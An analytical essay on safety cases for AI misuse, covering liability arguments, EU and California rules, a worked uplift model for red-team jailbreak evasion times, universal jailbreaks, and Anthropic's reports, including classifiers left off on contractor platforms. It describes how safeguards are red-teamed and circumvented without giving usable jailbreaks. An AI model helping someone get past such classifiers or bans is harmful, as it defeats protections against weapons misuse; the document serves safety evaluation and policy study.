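Makers of knives and cars are not held responsible for criminals who use their products. One view is that AI companies should be treated the same way, so that a company is responsible when its model gives a wrong dose or deletes a customer's files, but not when a burglar uses it to plan a burglary. American courts have sometimes reasoned this way, as in the fertiliser makers' case that Judge Roth cited. Holding companies responsible for criminals' use of their models could harm everyone else, because a company that fears blame for every crime will refuse many honest requests.

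The comparison with knives is convincing for help that is widely available anyway. A model that explains how locks work helps a burglar about as much as a library book does. The comparison is less convincing for expert help with a weapon, which a knife doesn't offer. An AI company also has more control than a knife maker, who never learns how the knives are used, because it runs the model on its own computers and handles each request. Releasing the weights gives up that control, which makes a downloadable model more like a knife, but the company chose to release it knowing that it couldn't take it back.

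The comparison is also confused, because it is about who should pay or go to prison, while a safety case is about whether the risk is acceptable. The criminal can be entirely to blame for an attack that the company could easily have prevented.

Another defence is that policing is the state's job, an argument the AEC also made about enemy attacks on reactors. This is true of investigating and punishing people, and of much of what an attacker does away from the model, such as buying chemicals, which the company can't observe. But the police aren't present when the model receives a request, and a three-hour attack will often be over before anybody reports it. The attackers may also live in countries that won't arrest them. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, which is a sensible way to divide the work. A safety case could rely on such an arrangement if it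 named the authority and explained what that authority had agreed to do.

The best defence is that the model is too weak to help attackers, since this requires no argument about safeguards. If experts try hard to get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards removed, and learn nothing they couldn't have found with a search engine, it hardly matters how easily somebody could jailbreak it. The argument also holds if someone steals the weights.

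This argument has limits. It is still a claim about attack, so a company has to address the subject and provide evidence. It covers only one kind of harm at a time, since a model that cannot help a weapons chemist may still write convincing romance scams. It can also go out of date quickly. According to the AI Security Institute, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025, so a company that described its early-2024 model as too weak would have had to test every successor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers typically use AI together with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different steps. A test of one model alone may therefore understate what that model contributes to an attack.

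### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with attack in two places. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the rules on robustness and cybersecurity, which apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their makers must address corrupted training data and adversarial examples, so the duty would cover an input like the altered stop sign.

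The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice, but it fits a paying customer less well. A regulator could say that a customer who breaks the terms of use is unauthorised, but calling that customer a third party is harder to justify. This part of the Act seems to assume that attackers come from outside.

The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates to 10 July 2025. The code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, addresses attack much more directly. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and further training. Developers must also leave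 a safety margin in case somebody circumvents the safeguards, and name the attackers their security is meant to stop, much as the design basis threat does for American reactors.

The code also asks for a report that closely resembles a safety case. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. One questionable exemption lets a company leave a model's weights unprotected if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense when a thief would gain nothing over the free model, but the wording leaves unclear whether the exemption covers a model that is weaker overall yet better at chemistry.

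California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature names both "malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework on how they assess and reduce such risks and how they protect unreleased weights. But the law sets no level of protection, and it prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

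| Rule | Covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Not yet applicable; starts on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Developers of general-purpose models | Applicable since 2 August 2025 and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Published; voluntary |
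| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | In force since January 2026 |

The European dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They reflect amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

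SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts, unless the information was already publicly available in much the same form. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the operations Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, even where AI agents did most of the work in between. A company could argue that this was meaningful oversight, so a similar attack would fall outside the definition even if its results were far worse.

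SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer has no duty under SB 53 to report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

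## A 2025 example safety case for safeguards against AI misuse

A developer that offers the public a model capable of helping with a serious attack needs an argument that its safeguards will defeat or discourage enough attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out such an argument for a hypothetical company. Unlike most attempts to bring attackers into a safety case, it calculates the expected harm, starting from experts' estimates of how often people will try to misuse the model. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no way to measure the risk, and Adelard's engineers graded attackers by skill instead of counting them.

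### The claim and the attackers it covers

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise a class of risks above a threshold T. The developer chooses T and its unit, such as expected deaths or financial losses per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can push the risk past T in only one way, by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that pathway stays below T.
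- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

The safety case defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. It therefore excludes experts, well-funded groups and governments from the calculation. Unlike the FAA's sentence on sabotage, this exclusion is a claim that needs evidence. Specialists have to examine the model's test results and confirm that the model would not help those other attackers enough to matter. The exclusion may be defensible for a weapon that experts already know how to make, but it would be much harder to defend for hacking, where AI models have given skilled intruders a great deal of help too.

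### Measuring the effort to get past the safeguards

The hypothetical company trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs separate programs, called classifiers, that screen every request and answer. It checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays for newly discovered jailbreaks and retrains its models against them every 24 hours. It tests these safeguards as follows:

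1. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway. The staff who build the safeguards don't see it.
2. Red-team members try to get the assistant to answer. Each answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give.
3. The company plots how many requests each tester has had answered against the time spent evading the safeguards.
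4. It adds time for banned accounts, combines the curves, and extends them beyond the length of the test.

The company tests bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the company adds to their recorded time whenever it would have banned them. A second red team measures how long it takes to open a new account despite the identity checks. Suppose a useful answer takes 0.3 days of work, and an attacker loses an account after every ten answers and needs two days to replace it. The bans then add 0.2 days per answer, for a total of 0.5 days.

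The daily retraining also needs adjusting for the test. A tester who found a jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests before the next update, whereas the specialists judge that a novice could benefit from at most three answers a day. During the test, the company therefore retrains after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. This correction is sensible, but the safeguards would look better than they are if the company retrained against every successful jailbreak in the test. In real use, it can retrain only against jailbreaks that its classifiers catch or that somebody reports.

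### From effort to expected harm

What Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model converts these times into a risk. It uses the following quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| t | Time an attacker will spend, which varies between attackers | Expert judgement |
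| P₀(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| P₁(t) | The same, with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day to an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading the safeguards to get r answers | Red team |

P₂(t), the chance of success with the protected assistant, follows from

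P₂(r/Q + E(r)) = P₁(r/Q).

In words, an attacker who needs r answers reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, because of the time spent evading the safeguards. The yearly risk in each situation is

R = a × D × (average of P(t) over all attempts),

and the assistant's contribution is R₂ − R₀. (The paper's printed formula for R₀ contains P₁, evidently a misprint, since its definitions call for P₀.)

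The paper puts useful requests at three per day at most, so Q = 3, but it gives no values for attempts, damage or chances of success. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* provides some illustrative values. It estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave a certain amount of help to people with science degrees. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths per year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

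Treat 0.15% as the risk without the assistant and 1.0% as the risk with an unprotected one. Suppose also that each answer costs half a day of evasion, and that the chance of success grows in proportion to the time spent. An attacker who needs 90 answers would take 90/3 = 30 days without safeguards. With them, the attacker needs another 90 × 0.5 = 45 days, or 75 in total. Everything takes 2.5 times as long, so an attacker who gives up after a fixed time has 1/2.5 of the former chance of success. The yearly probability becomes

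1.0% ÷ 2.5 = 0.4%,

and the assistant's contribution is

(0.4% − 0.15%) × 1.4 million ≈ 3,500 expected deaths per year.

Changing only the time per answer gives very different results:

| Evasion time per answer | Slowdown | Yearly probability | Extra expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0% | 12,000 |
| 0.1 days | 1.3 | 0.77% | 8,700 |
| 0.5 days | 2.5 | 0.40% | 3,500 |
| 1 day | 4 | 0.25% | 1,400 |
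| 2 days | 7 | 0.14% | 0 |

If T were 100 extra deaths per year, the company could release the assistant only if each answer took at least 1.8 days. In the last row, the formula gives a lower risk than having no assistant, because it assumes that attackers keep making the same requests however long the answers take. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant, so the extra risk there is zero.

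The result also depends on how the chance of success grows with the time spent, which no red team can measure. If it grew with the square of the time, because a half-finished project is of little use, the half-day safeguard would divide the risk by 2.5² = 6.25. The extra deaths would fall from 3,500 to about 140. If a few early answers gave most of the help, the safeguard would reduce the risk by less than the table suggests.

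Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and advise caution wherever the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details. This is a good reason to use the model to find out which inputs matter, but a weaker reason to rely on it for the top claim, which depends on whether a number is below a threshold. The company can choose pessimistic values for the parameters, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would "cry wolf" and burden AI companies unnecessarily.

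### Do hired testers resemble attackers?

The safety case requires each tester to be more competent, on average, than a novice attacker, and at least as well equipped. The company hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards and pays them a bonus for raising the estimated risk. They own no shares in the company, since owning shares might tempt them to go easy on it. The company drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues, and also pays members of the public who break the safeguards. Testers may start with the easiest requests, whereas an attacker has to make requests in the order the project requires. All this should make the measured times shorter than a novice's.

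The comparison is weaker in other respects. Criminals can buy stolen access keys, but contractors can't legally do so, and experts have to guess how much time a key would save. Some of the real requests may be too dangerous to show to testers. The company can substitute safer ones, but then has to show that it trained its safeguards just as thoroughly on both kinds. Because there are fewer testers than users, Clymer and colleagues have the tests continue after release, with months to search for jailbreaks and a budget for buying them on black markets. This helps only if the testers search where attackers find their methods.

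### Can experts estimate the number of attempts?

The estimated number of attempts has the least evidence behind it. The biological misuse that Anthropic has detected doesn't give a yearly rate. GovAI's estimate combines historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events, and it depends on how well past attackers represent future ones.

The uplift model also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same whether or not the assistant exists. If its release instead doubled the number of people who try, the yearly probability in the half-day example would be 0.8% instead of 0.4%, and the extra deaths would rise from 3,500 to about 9,200. The extra deaths more than double because the risk without the assistant stays at 0.15%.

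*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Mavroudis and Papadatos, 2025) drops this assumption. Its nine models of cyberattacks estimate separately how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the same models, explains that this distinguishes AI that creates new attackers from AI that lets existing ones attack more often.

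A commenter on the post doubted that multiplying such estimates is better than asking experts directly for the total damage, because the factors affect each other. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will try it, and if losses grow, defenders will improve their protection. This is a fair reason not to trust the total very far, and it applies to the 2025 safety case too. But the separate estimates are still worth having, because an expert who gives only a total has to make the same judgements without showing them, and a reviewer can't tell whether two experts disagree about the number of attackers or their skill.

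### When everyone uses the same jailbreak

In the worked example, an attacker spends half a day on every answer. But an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. Suppose that takes five hours, as it took the AI Security Institute's testers with one model. If the jailbreak kept working, an attacker with 60 days would lose about 1% of that time, and the extra deaths would be about 11,900 instead of 3,500. An attacker who copied the jailbreak from a website would lose almost no time. The safety case therefore has to distinguish the time needed to get the first answer from the time needed for each later one.

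Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent. Expected harm is a sum over attempts, so this assumption doesn't affect it as long as the chance of success for each attempt is right. But a published jailbreak raises all those chances at once, and times measured before its publication don't reflect the change. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes how easily this can happen. To compare four leading models, FAR.AI combined publicly available jailbreaks and a few of its own into about 1,500 attacks. Two of the models failed, yielding hundreds of universal jailbreaks. The test left out attackers who adjust their method after each refusal, so withstanding it is a minimum standard.

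To plan for the worst case, the paper simulates a complete failure of the safeguards on a chosen day and tracks the risk from then on. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass T, because attackers need time to use their new access. The company promises to correct the problem within one month of discovering it, by improving its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. If the correction takes the whole month, the company has about two months to notice the jailbreak.

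The simulation assumes that publication doesn't itself attract attackers. If it does, those two months shrink. Attackers may also keep a good method secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models one reason to wait before using it, which is that the same jailbreak becomes more valuable as AI systems become more capable. The company's own testers might find the method independently, but a lack of visible attacks would be poor evidence that no method exists.

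Whether developers will respond in time is also uncertain. The evidence for the one-month promise is the company's own policy, which shows that the company intends to keep the promise but not that it can. Clymer and colleagues suggest running drills before release, and the results would be better evidence. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that real developers set their own timetables for fixing safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers.

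Companies also need a way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lacked, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use, and is easy to find. These properties would do most to invalidate the paper's time estimates, so the scale could help companies decide when to recalculate the risk, although a score doesn't convert into expected harm.

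Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open question. They also say the argument is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm. The argument therefore suits a long weapons project much better than a three-hour cyberattack.

### Too weak to help, or too well protected

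In Google DeepMind's view, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a developer can make two kinds of safety case about misuse. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harm, using tests of its capabilities as evidence. In a "red teamed" case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that the mitigations are good enough, using attacks on them as evidence. The hypothetical company in the example safety case needs the second kind because, without safeguards, its assistant would give attackers meaningful help.

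A case that relies on red-teaming is harder to maintain than an inability case, because it can fail as soon as somebody publishes a jailbreak. An inability case mainly needs rechecking when the developer releases a stronger model or when people learn to get more out of the existing one.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind want red teams to have extra advantages, since a real attacker may put in much more effort. Testers might know exactly how the mitigations work, or face a deliberately weakened version. The developer then has to judge how far these advantages make up for the difference in effort. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, relating this to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model is one attempt to relate the two.

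UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one possible approach and also mentions making society more resilient. Better-protected power stations, for example, would reduce an attacker's chance of success or the damage from an attack, even if the assistant's safeguards stayed the same. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some developers and outside researchers had begun to explore documents inspired by safety cases, and structured ways to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk.

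### Anthropic's argument about its own models

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 uses both kinds of argument. For its less capable models, the company argues that even full access would give attackers little help towards a catastrophe. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, 2.53 times the internet group's score.

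Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger protection at 2.8 times, but the margin of error on Opus 4's result was 13 percentage points either way, so the true ratio could have been about 3. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway, because it could no longer rule out the need for them, and has required them for all models of similar or greater ability.

For the protected models, the argument resembles the 2025 example. Anthropic expects the main threat to come from non-experts who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that preserve the quality of the answers. It gives chemical weapons a lower priority than biological ones, reasoning that an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a comparable catastrophe and might be caught along the way. Anthropic doesn't claim to protect its model weights from sophisticated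 insiders or government-backed thieves. It is also less confident about an attacker who gets a detailed plan in a single session and then works without the model.

The evidence includes classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, and a bounty programme with more than 100 active participants per month. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than the paper's novice could spend. But participants test against only eight biological questions, so the results depend on how well those eight represent a long project. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that testing had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had effective remedies for all of them.

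Two details weaken the comparison between testing and real use. Some customers work without the classifiers, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and government users with security clearances. A red team's evasion times don't apply to them, so the argument depends on vetting and account security. Anthropic had also given less priority to reviewing conversations after the event, which it had described in 2025 as a possible way to identify jailbreaks in use, because it had not found the reviews "actionable enough to prioritize". That may be a reasonable use of staff time, but it makes Anthropic less likely to notice attacks that the real-time classifiers miss.

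The report concludes that the contribution to catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic says it is hard to be more exact because the company is unsure how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but without one it is hard for a reader to tell how much worse the safeguards would have to get before the conclusion changed.

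### Eleven months without the classifiers

Six months later, Anthropic changed that verdict to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the biological classifiers did not run on the systems where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging. Outside vendors screened the contractors, often inadequately, and Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor.

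Of the claims in the 2025 example, the one that failed at Anthropic was that the safeguards stay in place. The paper supports that claim with the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards, but Anthropic had switched them off itself. Red-team results could not have revealed the problem, since the classifiers may have worked well wherever they were running. A better safety case would list every route to the model and require evidence, such as automatic test requests, that the classifiers are active on each. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

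Anthropic later searched the conversations with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody did serious harm, although it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

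In a second incident, Anthropic fixed the problem quickly but was slow to notice it. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning about it, well within the paper's one-month limit. But the route had been open for several weeks, and the company learned of it from an outside tip.

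The August report also changed a capability threshold from AI that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a safety case should record it prominently, because readers could otherwise mistake a changed threshold for a safer model.

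### What outside reviewers said

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which assessed four companies, found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse were robust, but that neither had published a full, valid safety case. It found almost no information about safeguards in DeepMind's report, even though DeepMind's researchers had described what a red-teamed safety case should contain.

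Outside review of Anthropic's February report focused on the risks from automated R&D. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had access to some unpublished material, but its review did not cover the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, where the missing classifiers later came to light.

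The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the revised February verdict as a sign that there could be more errors. Zvi also pointed out that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models because of cybersecurity incidents, although the structure of its argument did not directly address cyberattacks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. By mid-August 2026, the trust had not asked for one.
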